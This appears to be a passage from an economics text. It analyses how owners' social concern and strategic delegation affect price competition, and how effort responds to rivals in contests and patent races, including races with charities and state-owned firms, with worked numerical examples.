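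An owner who could choose a negative weight would do so. With the original substitutes and a profit-seeking rival, firm 1's most profitable weight is −0.47. The owner would want a manager who counts customers' gains as a loss, because that manager would charge 0.206 and firm 2 would raise its price to 0.182 in response. Few companies could write such a goal into a charter, but a concern about harm can have the same effect on prices.

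### What a sincere owner gives up

Some owners adopt consumer concern because they sincerely care about consumers. In the example with θ = 0.2, firm 1 gives up 0.0041 of profit, and the two firms' customers gain a total of 0.0143, about three and a half times as much. About a quarter of this gain comes from firm 2's price cut. Most of the gain is a transfer from the two firms, which together lose 0.0119, but total surplus still rises a little because people buy more.

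At a weight of 0.2, the owner values the buyers' gain at only 0.0029, which is less than the profit lost. By its own standards, the firm would be better off if it had no concern, or at least if firm 2 thought it had none. If firm 1 could keep its concern secret, so that firm 2 kept its price at 0.167, firm 1 would charge 0.148 and earn 0.0762, and consumer surplus would be 0.395. A mildly concerned owner in this market therefore has a reason to hide that concern, or to leave pricing to a manager who cares only about profit.

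But when the weight on social concern exceeds about 0.32, the owner values the buyers' gain more than the firm's loss. At 0.44, the median weight in the shareholder survey mentioned earlier, firm 1's profit falls to 0.0640 and consumer surplus rises to 0.422. The owner values the buyers' gain at 0.016, which exceeds the 0.013 loss in profit.

### How harm concern softens price competition

In the table, firm 1, the harm-minded firm, raises its price by 0.006, and firm 2 responds by raising its own by 0.002. If firm 2 had not responded, firm 1's profit would have fallen from 0.0772 to 0.0771. Instead, it rises to 0.0780. Firm 2's profit rises more because it also gains customers.

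These changes are small because the concern covers the whole industry's damage. When firm 1 raises its price and loses ten sales, firm 2 picks up eight of them, so the price rise prevents the damage from only two. A firm that counted only the damage from its own products would react five times as strongly to the same weight.

*Profitable Strategic Environmental Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hirose, Lee and Matsumura, 2015) studies this narrower concern. Each owner tells the manager to treat each unit of the firm's own emissions as a cost, even though the firm pays nobody for it. Some companies do something similar. The paper cites a 2013 survey in which ExxonMobil, Walt Disney, Walmart and Microsoft were among the firms using an internal carbon price of 6 to 60 dollars a ton for planning.

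In their model, both owners choose a positive internal price solely to increase profit. The results below assume γ = 0.8 and one unit of emissions per unit of output.

| | Internal price on own emissions | Market price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither firm has harm concern** | 0 | 0.167 | 0.077 | 0.386 |
| **Each owner chooses separately** | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.098 | 0.332 |
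| **The owners choose together** | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.139 | 0.139 |

In the last row, each firm still sets its own price, but both charge what a monopolist owning the two firms would. Hirose and colleagues observe that antitrust law clearly forbids firms to agree on prices, but it is less clear whether it forbids them to agree on how much to care about emissions.

If only firm 1 adopts an internal price, the best level for it is 0.066. Firm 1 then earns 0.080, while firm 2, which seeks only profit, earns 0.092. Adopting the internal price raises firm 1's profit, but firm 1 would earn even more if firm 2 had adopted one instead. Firm 2 still has an incentive to adopt one, because each owner's best internal price rises slightly when the other's does.

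Firm 1's concern reduces harm but leaves buyers worse off. In the first table, it lowers industry output by 0.0046 and consumer surplus by 0.0038, while the two firms' combined profit rises by 0.0030. Society gains only if each unit sold does damage of more than about 0.17, roughly the price. If the true damage is 0.05 per unit, as firm 1 assumes, its concern makes society slightly worse off. A sincere owner who looks only at profit and harm might not notice this loss, because both improve.

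### When one firm sets its price first

Suppose that firm 1 announces its price and firm 2 then responds. Without social concern, the leader charges 0.206 and earns 0.080. The follower undercuts this price and earns 0.092, more than the leader, as is usual in price competition.

Harm concern can reverse this. In Hirose and colleagues' model, the leader adopts none because it can simply announce a high price. The follower can't commit to a high price in the same way, because it will want to undercut the leader once the leader has moved. Its owner therefore gives the manager an internal price on emissions, 0.091 in this example. The follower now charges 0.238, and the leader, expecting this, charges slightly less, 0.233. Both firms earn more than before, with the leader earning 0.102 and the follower 0.098. This first-mover advantage became the main result of the published version, *Environmental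 corporate social responsibility* (Hirose, Lee and Matsumura, 2017).

In *Environmental corporate social responsibility under price competition and the second‐mover advantage*, Park and Lee (2023) let firms choose the order in which they adopt environmental concerns and set prices. In their model, the firm with the weaker concern becomes the price leader.

### Promises, taxes and state-owned rivals

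Promises about emissions per unit of output soften competition less than the emission caps described earlier. Hirose and colleagues find that a firm never gains from making a per-unit promise if its rival has not made one. An industry association would impose such promises only when the products are close substitutes, with γ above 2/3. Hirose and colleagues suggest that where products are less alike, a per-unit promise is more likely to reflect benevolence, advertising or a wish to prevent regulation.

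*Emission tax and strategic environmental corporate social responsibility in a Cournot–Bertrand comparison* (Xu, Chen and Lee, 2021) adds an emission tax to a market with two private firms that have production costs and can pay to clean up. If the government sets the tax first, firms follow the usual pattern of showing no concern for harm under quantity competition and some under price competition. Under price competition, the concern is strongest when γ is about 0.7. A firm gains little from its rival's response when the products are more distinct, and it loses too many customers by charging more when they are nearly identical.

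If the firms commit before the government sets the tax, firms that compete in quantities also adopt harm concern, and they adopt more of it than firms that compete in prices, which reverses the ranking. The government also sets a lower tax than it would if it moved first. A firm can thus have a reason to show restraint even when its rival will take advantage of that restraint.

In the last section, a private firm competing in quantities with a state-owned one gave its manager a negative environmental incentive. Xu and colleagues find that under price competition in the same model, the private owner instead rewards its manager for environmental concern, while the state-owned firm's incentive turns negative. This fits the private firm's interest in keeping prices up. However, this mixed-market result does not apply to two private firms, which both choose positive harm concern when they compete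 in prices.

### If buyers will pay for responsibility

So far, a firm's concern has affected buyers only through prices. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm note that their zero-concern result depends on this assumption. If some buyers prefer to shop at a responsible firm, its concern makes its product more distinctive, which can weaken competition instead of intensifying it.

The result changes if buyers will pay slightly more for firm 1's product because they approve of its θ of 0.2. A premium of 0.011, or about 7 percent of the original price, brings firm 1's profit back to 0.0772, and with any larger premium the firm gains from its concern. Firm 2 would still cut its price. An observer who saw a consumer-minded firm doing well in a price war would therefore need to check whether customers were paying extra because of its mission before concluding that the theory had failed.

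### Choosing between prices and quantities

Firms can sometimes choose whether to compete in prices or quantities. A manufacturer might offer a retailer a fixed price for any number of units, or a fixed number of units for whatever price they fetch. Miller and Pazgal cite the standard result that two profit-seeking firms selling substitutes will both choose quantity contracts, which keep prices higher.

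Kopel (2015), in *Price and Quantity Contracts in a Mixed Duopoly*, finds that price and quantity contracts may coexist when one firm is socially concerned. Which contract is best depends on how strong that concern is and how fierce the competition is. Welfare can be lower under price competition than under quantity competition, the reverse of the usual ranking.

The mode of competition can also change in the running example. Suppose each firm first chooses a price or quantity contract, and firm 1 judges the outcome by its own objective, profit plus θ times consumer surplus. At θ = 0.2, both firms choose quantity contracts. At θ = 0.8, both choose price contracts, whatever the other does. Firm 2 switches because a strongly consumer-minded rival will expand output partly to lower firm 2's price, for the benefit of firm 2's customers. If firm 2 fixes its price in advance, firm 1's extra output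 can no longer lower it, so firm 1 produces less. Firm 2 earns 0.040 when both use price contracts and 0.031 when both use quantity contracts. A very strong concern can thus move a market into price competition, where, according to the rest of this section, consumer concern is unprofitable.

Miller and Pazgal go further and show that the mode may not matter at all. In their model, each owner pays the manager according to the firm's own profit plus some weight on the rival's profit. The owners choose these weights first and the managers then compete. At γ = 0.8, the outcome is the same either way:

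| | Weight on the rival's profit | Price | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Managers set prices** | +0.67 | 0.300 | 0.389 | 0.117 |
| **Managers set quantities** | −0.29 | 0.300 | 0.389 | 0.117 |

Price-setting managers would otherwise compete harder than their owners want, so the owners make them care about the rival's profit. Owners of quantity-setting firms instead make their managers somewhat spiteful toward the rival, which leads them to produce more. The resulting price lies between 0.167, the price under ordinary price competition, and 0.357, the price under ordinary quantity competition.

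An owner who sets a manager's pay is in effect choosing a point on the rival's reaction function. If the pay scheme is flexible enough to produce the same reaction functions under price and quantity competition, owners face the same choice in both modes, and the outcome is the same. The weights in the pay scheme still have to differ between the modes. An owner who mistook price competition for quantity competition and rewarded spite would make the price war worse.

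Consumer concern is not flexible enough to produce this equivalence. Even if owners could choose negative weights, two price-setting firms would each choose −0.67 and earn 0.104, compared with the 0.113 that quantity-setting firms earn with their positive weights of 0.16. Pay based on profit and sales doesn't produce it either, because it shifts a manager's reaction function up or down without changing its slope. But with too much flexibility, the theory no longer makes a specific prediction. Miller and Pazgal show that if owners can set the slope and height of the reaction function separately, any combination of positive prices and outputs that fits demand can be an equilibrium.

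According to *Price vs. Quantity in duopoly with strategic delegation*, the usual differences between price and quantity competition also return when there are network effects, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each buyer as more people use it. This happens even if owners pay managers on relative profit. If the firms can choose their mode, there are equilibria in which one sets a price and the other a quantity.

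## In a winner-take-all race, does effort by one firm discourage or provoke the other?

With linear demand, a firm produces less when its competitor produces more if both choose quantities, and cuts its price when its competitor does if both choose prices. In a race, a competitor's extra effort can either raise or lower a firm's own. A newspaper might hire more reporters when a small competitor starts chasing the same scoop, then let some go when that competitor triples its team. A firm's response depends on who is ahead, when it pays for its effort, what the loser gets, and whether each side can see the other's progress. All the firms in this section want only profit.

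### The lottery contest

The simplest standard model of a race is the lottery contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total effort, as if each unit of effort were a ticket in a draw. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts that two newspapers spend on a scoop worth 1 to each of them. Newspaper 2's expected profit is

x₂ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₂

and setting the derivative with respect to x₂ to zero gives its reaction function:

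x₂ = √x₁ − x₁

If newspaper 1 spends 0.04, newspaper 2 does best to spend 0.16. As newspaper 1's spending rises to 0.25, newspaper 2's best reply rises to 0.25 as well. Beyond that point the best reply falls, reaching zero when newspaper 1 spends 1, the whole value of the scoop.

Newspaper 2's reaction function is therefore hump-shaped, peaking where the two newspapers spend the same amount. If newspaper 1 increases its effort, newspaper 2 does the same when it is ahead but cuts back when it is behind. The cross-partial derivative of newspaper 2's profit is (x₂ − x₁) / (x₁ + x₂)³, so its sign depends only on which newspaper is spending more.

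This happens because an extra reporter is most likely to change the outcome when the contest is close. If the weaker newspaper adds staff, the contest gets closer, and the stronger one has more reason to add staff too. If the stronger newspaper adds staff, the outcome becomes more certain, and the weaker one gains less from each reporter it employs.

When the prize is worth v₁ to firm 1 and v₂ to firm 2, firm 1's equilibrium effort is v₁²v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)² and firm 2's is v₁v₂² / (v₁ + v₂)². The table holds v₂ at 1.

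| Firm 1's prize | Effort of firm 1 | Effort of firm 2 | Firm 2's chance of winning | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.111 | 0.222 | 67% | 0.444 |
| **1** | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% | 0.250 |
| **2** | 0.444 | 0.222 | 33% | 0.111 |

When firm 1's prize rises from 0.5 to 1, firm 2 raises its effort from 0.222 to 0.25. When firm 1's prize rises again, from 1 to 2, firm 2 lowers its effort back to 0.222. Firm 2's profit falls both times. A more motivated opponent always reduces firm 2's profit, but it can either raise or lower firm 2's effort.

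The hump also determines what a firm would do if it could commit to its effort in advance. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that the favorite commits to more effort than it would choose if both moved at once, and the underdog to less. In the example, a favorite with a prize of 2 would commit to spending 1, which makes firm 2 give up, and the favorite's profit would rise from 0.889 to 1. An underdog with a prize of 0.5 would cut its spending from 0.111 to 0.063. Firm 2 would then cut its own from 0.222 to 0.188, and both firms would earn more. In Fudenberg and Tirole's terms, the favorite is a top dog and the underdog a puppy dog, so both columns of the table in the first section can apply to a single race. Between two equal firms, the slope at the equilibrium is zero, and neither gains by committing to anything but 0.25.

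Adding a third firm changes this. Each of three equal firms puts in effort of 0.222, less than its opponents' combined 0.444, so it will cut back if one of them does more. If one firm can move first, it raises its effort to 0.375, and the other two cut theirs to 0.188 each. The first mover's profit rises from 0.111 to 0.125. Total effort also rises, because the followers cut less than the leader adds. Hinnosaar (2018) proves in *Optimal sequential contests* that letting later players see earlier players' effort always raises total effort. Five players who move one after another put in more total effort than 24 who move at once.

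### Patent races that firms pay for in advance

Models of patent races add time to the lottery contest by making the date of discovery random. If a firm works at a discovery rate of x per year, its chance of making the discovery in any short interval is x times the length of the interval, as long as nobody has made it yet. A firm working alone at a rate of 0.25 would wait four years on average. The waiting time has an exponential distribution, which is memoryless, so a firm that has searched for ten years is no closer to success than one that began yesterday.

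In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm pays for its whole research program on the first day, much as if it were building a laboratory. Let P be the prize, r the discount rate and c(x₂) the cost of the laboratory. Firm 2's expected profit is

P × x₂ / (r + x₁ + x₂) − c(x₂)

The cross-partial derivative is

P × (x₂ − x₁ − r) / (r + x₁ + x₂)³

Firm 2 therefore speeds up when firm 1 does only if its own discovery rate exceeds firm 1's by more than the discount rate. Two firms with equal rates never meet this condition, so when their rates are close, their efforts are strategic substitutes, meaning that more effort by one discourages the other.

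For example, suppose that the prize is 1, the discount rate is 5 percent and each unit of x costs 1. Firm 2's reaction function is

x₂ = √(0.05 + x₁) − (0.05 + x₁)

This is the lottery contest's reaction function with 0.05 added to the rival's effort. Impatience has the same effect as a small third competitor, and if r were zero the two models would be identical. Firm 2's reaction curve now peaks at x₁ = 0.2, where its rate is 0.25. In equilibrium both firms choose 0.248, slightly past the peak. If firm 1 built a bigger laboratory and worked at a rate of 0.4, firm 2 would build a smaller one and work at 0.221.

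A third firm would reduce each firm's rate from 0.248 to 0.214. The discovery would still come sooner, after about 1.6 years on average instead of 2, because three slower firms together search faster than two.

### Patent races that firms pay for as they go

Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated the model, in a paper also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, so that firms keep paying for research until one of them wins, as they would with researchers' salaries. This change reverses the slope of each firm's response to its rival's effort.

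The clearest derivation is in Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, which also lets the loser receive something, for instance by imitating the winner. Let L be the loser's payoff and W the value to firm 2 of still being in the race. With a running cost of ½x₂² per year, W satisfies

rW = x₂(P − W) + x₁(L − W) − ½x₂²

The left side is the interest firm 2 could earn on W if it had the money in the bank. On the right, winning would turn W into P, losing would turn it into L, and in the meantime the firm pays its researchers. Firm 2's best effort is

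x₂ = P − W

Winning ends the race, so the gain from winning is the prize minus the value of the race the firm would otherwise still be in. Firm 1's effort affects firm 2's choice only through W. If staying in the race is worth more than losing it (W > L), a faster rival makes an unwelcome loss more likely. W falls, the gap between P and W widens, and firm 2 speeds up. If losing is worth more than staying in (L > W), a faster rival makes W rise, and firm 2 slows down. The slope of firm 2's reaction function is

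slope = (W − L) / (r + x₁ + x₂)

When the loser gets nothing, the reaction curve slopes upward whether firm 2 works faster or slower than firm 1, so it no longer has a hump. More effort by one firm therefore provokes more effort by the other, because a firm that can profit by racing values the race at more than zero.

A drug company learns that a competitor has sped up and must decide whether to put more effort into its own project. If it has to pay in advance, extra effort costs as much as before but is less likely to lead to a win, because the competitor may well finish first. The company will therefore want to put in less effort unless it is clearly ahead. If it instead pays salaries until somebody wins, a faster competitor also shortens the time for which it pays them, so the expected cost of extra effort falls along with the expected benefit. Winning soon also becomes more valuable,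 because a month without a discovery now leaves the company in a race it is less likely to win than before.

In Doraszelski's numerical example, the prize is about 0.23, the loser gets nothing and the discount rate is 5 percent. Each firm works at a rate of 0.167, and the race lasts three years on average. If firm 1 raised its rate to 0.25, firm 2 would raise its own to 0.178. Adding a third firm would raise every firm's rate to 0.189, whereas in Loury's model it lowers every firm's rate.

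The slopes near a tie are shallow in both models, so a firm that could commit first would raise its profit by less than 1 percent. In the race with costs paid in advance, it would choose a rate of 0.28 instead of 0.248 to discourage its rival. In the race with running costs, it would choose 0.155 instead of 0.167 to avoid provoking its rival.

The contrast between the two models also depends partly on how effort is measured. When firm 1 speeds up to 0.25 in the race with running costs, firm 2 works faster but expects to do so for less time, and its expected total spending falls from 0.036 to 0.033. Firm 2's monthly research budget therefore shows escalation, even though its expected spending on the whole project shows a retreat. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, objects to calling the two models' results opposite because one describes a lump sum and the other a rate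 of spending.

Most research requires both equipment and researchers. Vickers sketches a model in which firms buy equipment at the start and pay researchers until one firm wins. Under some simplifying assumptions, an additional competitor either raises both kinds of spending or lowers both, but the theory doesn't determine which.

### What the loser gets

A company that loses a patent race can often copy the invention or design around the patent. Doraszelski considers the opposite extreme from winner-take-all, in which the loser can imitate immediately and for free, so both firms get 0.23 whoever makes the discovery. Each then works at a rate of only 0.073, and the slope is about −0.37, so if one firm works harder, the other works less. With these numbers, effort by one firm still provokes the other until the loser's payoff reaches about 0.12, just over half of the winner's.

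Judged by their combined profit, firms switch from too much research to too little at the same point. When the loser gets nothing, each firm exerts effort of 0.167 because it ignores the harm its effort does to the other, while 0.085 would maximize their combined profit. When the loser gets the full prize, each exerts effort of 0.073, while 0.129 would maximize combined profit.

Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, point out that the formula for the chance of winning in a lottery contest means that extra effort by the leader always discourages the laggard. They propose an alternative formula whose cross-partial derivative is 2a(x − y), where x and y are the two firms' efforts. If a is positive, the laggard retreats as in the lottery contest. If a is negative, extra effort by the leader makes the laggard's effort more productive, so the laggard escalates,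 and the leader retreats when the laggard does more. Sorokin and Matros suggest that the negative case fits industries with weak patent protection, where the leader's knowledge spreads through reverse engineering or employees who change jobs.

Weak protection thus has opposite effects on a laggard's effort in the two models, because knowledge leaks at different times. In Doraszelski's model, the loser can copy the finished discovery, so a laggard can wait and works less. In Sorokin and Matros's examples, a laggard learns from the leader's research while the prize is still open, and it works more because it has to keep working to use what it learns.

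### When one firm pulls ahead

Vickers remarks that the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde are not really models of races, because in a race past effort matters. When a firm's chance of discovery does not depend on its past effort, it can work faster than its rival but can never have a lead.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) let firms build up experience that improves their chances. In their simplest model, each firm either does research at a fixed pace or quits for good. One firm alone would make a profit, but if both kept going until the discovery, both would expect a loss. Even the slightest head start is then enough to keep the other firm out. If firm 1 begins a day earlier and firm 2 enters anyway, firm 1 will be the first to have enough experience to profit from continuing against a competitor. Firm 2 would still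 expect to lose money by continuing at that point, so it would quit. Since firm 2 can foresee that it would quit and waste whatever it had spent, it never begins.

Luck plays a part in this model, and firm 2 might have an almost even chance of making the discovery first if it stayed in the race. It still drops out because it can never become the favorite. Firm 1 then does its research as a monopolist would, at least until someone finds a way to overtake it.

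A firm that is behind can overtake its rival through a lucky breakthrough. Fudenberg and colleagues split the research into two stages, such as finding a promising compound and then turning it into a drug. The firm with less experience may still find the compound first, and its rival may then give up. This possibility can be enough to keep the laggard in the race. A breakthrough sometimes helps more if it comes early. A rival that has spent only a short time on the first stage will quit when it learns of the breakthrough, but one with enough experience will carry on because it expects to finish that stage soon.

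A laggard can also catch up in secret. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm sees its rival's progress one period late. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step, or sprint and take two, but sprinting costs more per step. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has taken more steps in total wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

Suppose that the prize is 10, a normal step costs 1 and a sprint costs 3. The outcomes near the finish are as follows:

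- **Both firms are one step from the finish.** Both sprint, and each expects to earn 2. They would earn 4 each if both kept to the normal pace, but then either could sprint and earn 7.
- **The leader has one step left and the follower has two.** The follower quits with probability 0.6 and sprints with probability 0.4. The leader keeps to the normal pace with probability 0.6 and sprints with probability 0.4. Neither can afford to be predictable. If the leader were sure to keep to the normal pace, the follower would sprint and force a tie, and if the leader were sure to sprint, the follower would quit.
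- **The follower is two or more steps behind.** The follower quits, and the leader finishes at the normal pace.

A larger prize makes tied firms sprint for longer, but it does not bring a firm that is two steps behind back into the race. With a prize of 20, tied firms would start sprinting with six steps left instead of two. Shorter delays favor the leader, and as the delay approaches zero, even the smallest lead becomes decisive again.

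### How effort changes with the score

In the models of Fudenberg and his coauthors, firms choose among only two or three levels of effort. In Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), effort can vary freely and progress depends partly on luck. In their main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them narrows.

In a small example from Vickers's thesis, the first firm to complete three stages wins a prize of 1. Running costs are ½x², as before, and there is no discounting. The table gives a firm's effort for each combination of stages it and its rival have left.

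| | Rival has 1 stage left | Rival has 2 stages left | Rival has 3 stages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm has 1 stage left** | 0.667 | 0.378 | 0.170 |
| **Firm has 2 stages left** | 0.250 | 0.359 | 0.308 |
| **Firm has 3 stages left** | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.299 |

Suppose each firm has two stages left, so that both exert effort of 0.359. If firm 1 completes a stage, firm 2's effort falls to 0.250, and firm 1's chance of winning rises to about 80 percent. If firm 2 then completes a stage too, firm 1's effort rises from 0.378 to 0.667, and firm 2's also rises to 0.667. A firm therefore works less when its rival's success breaks a tie and harder when that success restores one, much as in the lottery contest.

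A large lead makes both firms slow down. When one firm has one stage left and its rival has three, the leader's effort is only 0.170, and the rival has almost given up, with an effort of 0.069. The leader wins about 94 percent of the time from this position, so it has little reason to hurry. If it had two stages left instead of one, it would work nearly twice as hard because the race would be closer.

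Effort falls off even faster in a tug-of-war, where a firm wins by getting a certain number of stages ahead. In Vickers's solution, if the required margin is large, two level firms work at about 0.305 each. When one firm is two stages ahead, the leader works at 0.152 and the follower at 0.038. The leader always works 2ⁿ times as hard as the follower, where n is its lead in stages.

If luck plays no part, the leader may not need to respond to its rival. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, find that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone, and that competition affects its behavior only in the first stage, if at all. The effective leader can be the firm further from the finish, if that firm values the prize more highly, is more patient or does research more efficiently.

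Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, models firms that build up knowledge while they vary their effort, and finds that under some conditions the firm that is behind works to catch up rather than giving up. Laboratory experiments, covered in a later section, give the theory mixed support. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, observed the highest average effort among tied players, but in *Racing with uncertainty*, an experimental test of the 1987 model, leaders did not invest more than followers who were still reasonably close.

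## How does social concern change a race?

The firms in the last section wanted only profit. Suppose instead that two companies are racing to develop a vaccine, and one of them also cares about patients, which company wins, or the danger of hurried trials. The rival's reaction depends on which of these concerns the first company has.

### Winning, losing and waiting

Take the race with running costs, in which a firm working at rate x pays ½x² a year until somebody wins. Let W now stand for what winning is worth to firm 1, and L for what losing is worth to it. (The last section used W for the value of still being in the race.) With these payoffs, the last section's equations give firm 1's reaction function:

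x₁ = √((r + x₂)² + 2rW + 2x₂(W − L)) − (r + x₂)

The payoffs appear in two terms. The term 2rW comes from impatience, since a firm that discounts the future wants to win soon even without a rival. The term 2x₂(W − L) comes from the rival and grows with the rival's speed.

When the discount rate is 5 percent, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets nothing, two profit-seeking firms each work at a rate of 0.682. The discovery then takes just under nine months on average. Firm 2 seeks only profit throughout the table. The profits are in money, so they exclude any value firm 1 gets from its social concern.

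| | Effort of firm 1 | Effort of firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No concern** | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| **Consumer concern (W and L both rise by 0.5)** | 0.701 | 0.686 | 0.317 | 0.314 |
| **Winner concern (L falls by 0.5)** | 0.922 | 0.728 | 0.292 | 0.272 |
| **Harm concern (speed costs firm 1 twice as much)** | 0.385 | 0.594 | 0.302 | 0.406 |

### Consumer concern

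Patients benefit from a vaccine whoever develops it. A company that values their benefit at 0.5 therefore adds 0.5 to both W and L, and the gap between winning and losing stays at 1. Working faster only brings the patients' benefit forward, which matters to the company because it is impatient. Its effort rises by less than 3 percent, and its rival hardly reacts. The same concern would have no effect if the discount rate were zero, and at a rate of 20 percent it would raise the company's effort by about 8 percent, from 0.719 to 0.780.

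This result is much weaker than the one under quantity or price competition, where consumer concern changed the firm's behavior directly. It depends on the company believing that patients will do equally well whichever firm wins. Suppose instead that the company expects to sell the vaccine more cheaply than its rival would, so it puts the patients' benefit at 0.5 if it wins and 0.2 if it loses. Most of its consumer concern has then become winner concern, and it works at 0.846 while its rival works at 0.715.

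### Winner concern

In the table, the winner-minded firm counts its rival's victory as a loss of 0.5, so L is −0.5.

If the rival were doing no research, this concern would make no difference, because firm 1 could not lose the race. The concern raises firm 1's best effort from 0.5 to 0.623 when the rival works at 0.2, and from 0.682 to 0.906 when the rival works at 0.682. The rival then speeds up too, because its own best effort rises with firm 1's. Firm 1 settles at 0.922 and the rival at 0.728, and the discovery comes after a little over seven months.

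Firm 1's concern reduces the rival's chance of winning from 50 percent to 44 percent. But the rival's escalation makes the race worth less to firm 1. Counting the loss firm 1 would feel if the rival won, the race is worth 0.078 to it. The race would be worth 0.094 if firm 1 could hide both its concern and its effort, so that the rival's effort stayed at 0.682.

If both firms have the same winner concern, each works at a rate of 1. Each then values being in the race at zero, because its running costs and fear of losing offset the prize it may win.

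Whether the rival escalates depends on when the firms pay. Suppose each firm instead pays ½x² once, at the start. If neither firm has social concern, both choose a rate of 0.499. Firm 1's winner concern raises its rate to 0.602, and the rival lowers its rate slightly, to 0.495, as Loury's model implies.

In the race with running costs, the rival's expected total spending also falls, from 0.165 to 0.156, because the race ends sooner. So winner concern makes the rival spend slightly less in both versions, although it makes the rival work faster in only one.

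### Profit incentive and competitive threat

Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, extended Lee and Wilde's model and explained its outcome by two forces: the profit incentive, which is a firm's reason to innovate even if nobody else is trying to, and the competitive threat, which is its reason to innovate before a rival does. Ulph restated the model in *Strategic Manpower Policy and International Trade* (Ulph and Winters, 1994), defining each force as a level of effort. The profit incentive is the effort the firm would make if its rival did nothing, and the competitive threat is the effort it would make if its rival were infinitely fast.

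For example, suppose two firms compete in quantities and sell the same product at a price of 1 minus their total output. Both have costs of 0.4 per unit, and they are racing to patent a process that would lower the winner's cost to 0.2. Each earns 0.040 today. After the race, the winner will earn 0.111 and the loser 0.018. The winner therefore earns 0.071 more than it does today, which determines the profit incentive, and 0.093 more than if it had lost, which determines the competitive threat.

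As the rival speeds up from zero, the firm's effort moves steadily from the first level to the second. Effort therefore rises if the competitive threat is larger than the profit incentive and falls if the threat is smaller. Ulph and Winters find that the threat is typically larger when firms can't copy each other.

In the vaccine race, a profit-seeking firm has a profit incentive of 0.270 and a competitive threat of 1. Consumer concern raises only the profit incentive, to 0.341, and winner concern raises only the threat, to 1.5. Harm concern, in the form used in the table, lowers the profit incentive to 0.179 and the threat to 0.5.

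If a consumer-minded firm raced a winner-minded one, with the same weights of 0.5, the consumer-minded firm would work at 0.743 and the other at 0.927. The consumer-minded firm would be faster only if the discount rate were above 100 percent a year. *Races of Research and Development between Firms with Different Incentives to Innovate* (Delbono and Denicolò, 1991) shows more generally that which firm is more likely to win can depend on the ratio of the discount rate to the productivity of research spending when returns to research diminish smoothly. When research instead comes in indivisible projects, the firm with the higher profit incentive invests at least as much as the firm with the higher competitive threat.

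The policy question in this literature is whether a government should subsidize its own firm's research. A subsidy is similar to a visible social concern that makes the firm race harder. In Ulph and Winters' basic case, both firms' reaction curves slope upward, so the foreign firm responds to a small subsidy with more research, and the subsidizing country ends up worse off. Brander and Spencer had earlier found that such subsidies always help when two firms do research separately and then compete in quantities. Their result fails here because the foreign firm does not cut its research in response.

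### A firm that does not mind losing

If the prize is 1 and L exceeds 0.73 (the prize minus the profit incentive), a firm slows down when its rival speeds up.

A research charity might value a vaccine at 1 whether or not it is the one to develop it, so that W and L are both 1. It would work at 0.270 if it were alone. Against a profit-seeking company, it works at only 0.097, and it would stop altogether if the company were infinitely fast. The company works at 0.415, well below the 0.682 it would choose against another company like itself, because the charity is less likely to develop the vaccine first.

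Ordinary consumer concern can also have this effect, but an established company would need a great deal of it. If a firm earns a prize of P by winning and values the consumers' benefit at b whichever firm wins, its reaction curve slopes downward when b is greater than P²/(2r). With P = 1 and r = 0.05, b would have to be more than ten times the prize. If P were only 0.1, b would just have to exceed 0.1. So the charity's response comes as much from having little private gain from winning as from caring about patients.

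### A public firm in the race

*Regulating Innovative Activity* (Delbono and Denicolò, 1991; journal version 1993) studies a similar race between a private firm and a state-owned firm that maximizes welfare. In its model, two private firms do too much research because they duplicate each other's efforts. If a state-owned firm replaces one of them, both firms invest less, the innovation arrives later on average, and welfare is higher.

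*Essays on Mixed Oligopoly and Agricultural R&D* (Naseem, 2002) models a public firm that is indifferent about who wins and subtracts both firms' research costs from the value of the innovation. Its objective is therefore the same as the charity's, except that it also subtracts the rival's costs. The table shows the vaccine race with such a firm. Welfare is the expected value of the discovery minus both firms' costs.

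| | Effort of firm 1 | Effort of firm 2 | Average wait in years | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two profit-seeking firms** | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.73 | 0.636 |
| **Firm 1 is a public firm** | 0.271 | 0.542 | 1.23 | 0.729 |
| **Firm 1 is the charity** | 0.097 | 0.415 | 1.95 | 0.749 |
| **The best for society** | 0.200 | 0.200 | 2.50 | 0.800 |

The public firm improves on the private race, as Delbono and Denicolò found, but the charity does even better because it ignores its rival's costs. The public firm hurries to end the race because that would cut its rival's heavy spending. But it takes the rival's speed as given, even though its own hurry is part of the reason the rival spends so much. In this example, society would do about as well (0.730) if the public firm closed and left the research to one private company.

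According to *Cournot vs. Bertrand in mixed markets with R&D* (Basak and Wang, 2019), *R&D competition between public and private sectors* (Ishibashi and Matsumura, 2006) finds a similar problem in a patent race, where the public firm spends more on research than is best for society. In the vaccine example, the public firm also does too much, working at 0.271 when the social optimum is 0.2.

These results assume that the private winner's prize equals the full social value of the discovery. Naseem notes that Delbono and Denicolò justify this by supposing that a private winner could charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay. If a private winner captured only part of the value, two private firms would race less hard, and a slower race might no longer be an improvement.

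*Research-and-Development Competition in a Mixed Duopoly under Uncertainty and Easy Imitation* (Poyago-Theotoky, 1998) reaches nearly the opposite result about which firm puts in more effort. If the loser can easily imitate the winner, the public firm invests more than the private firm, which invests less than it would against another private firm. Compared with the social optimum, the public firm does too much research and the private firm too little. The effect on welfare is ambiguous.

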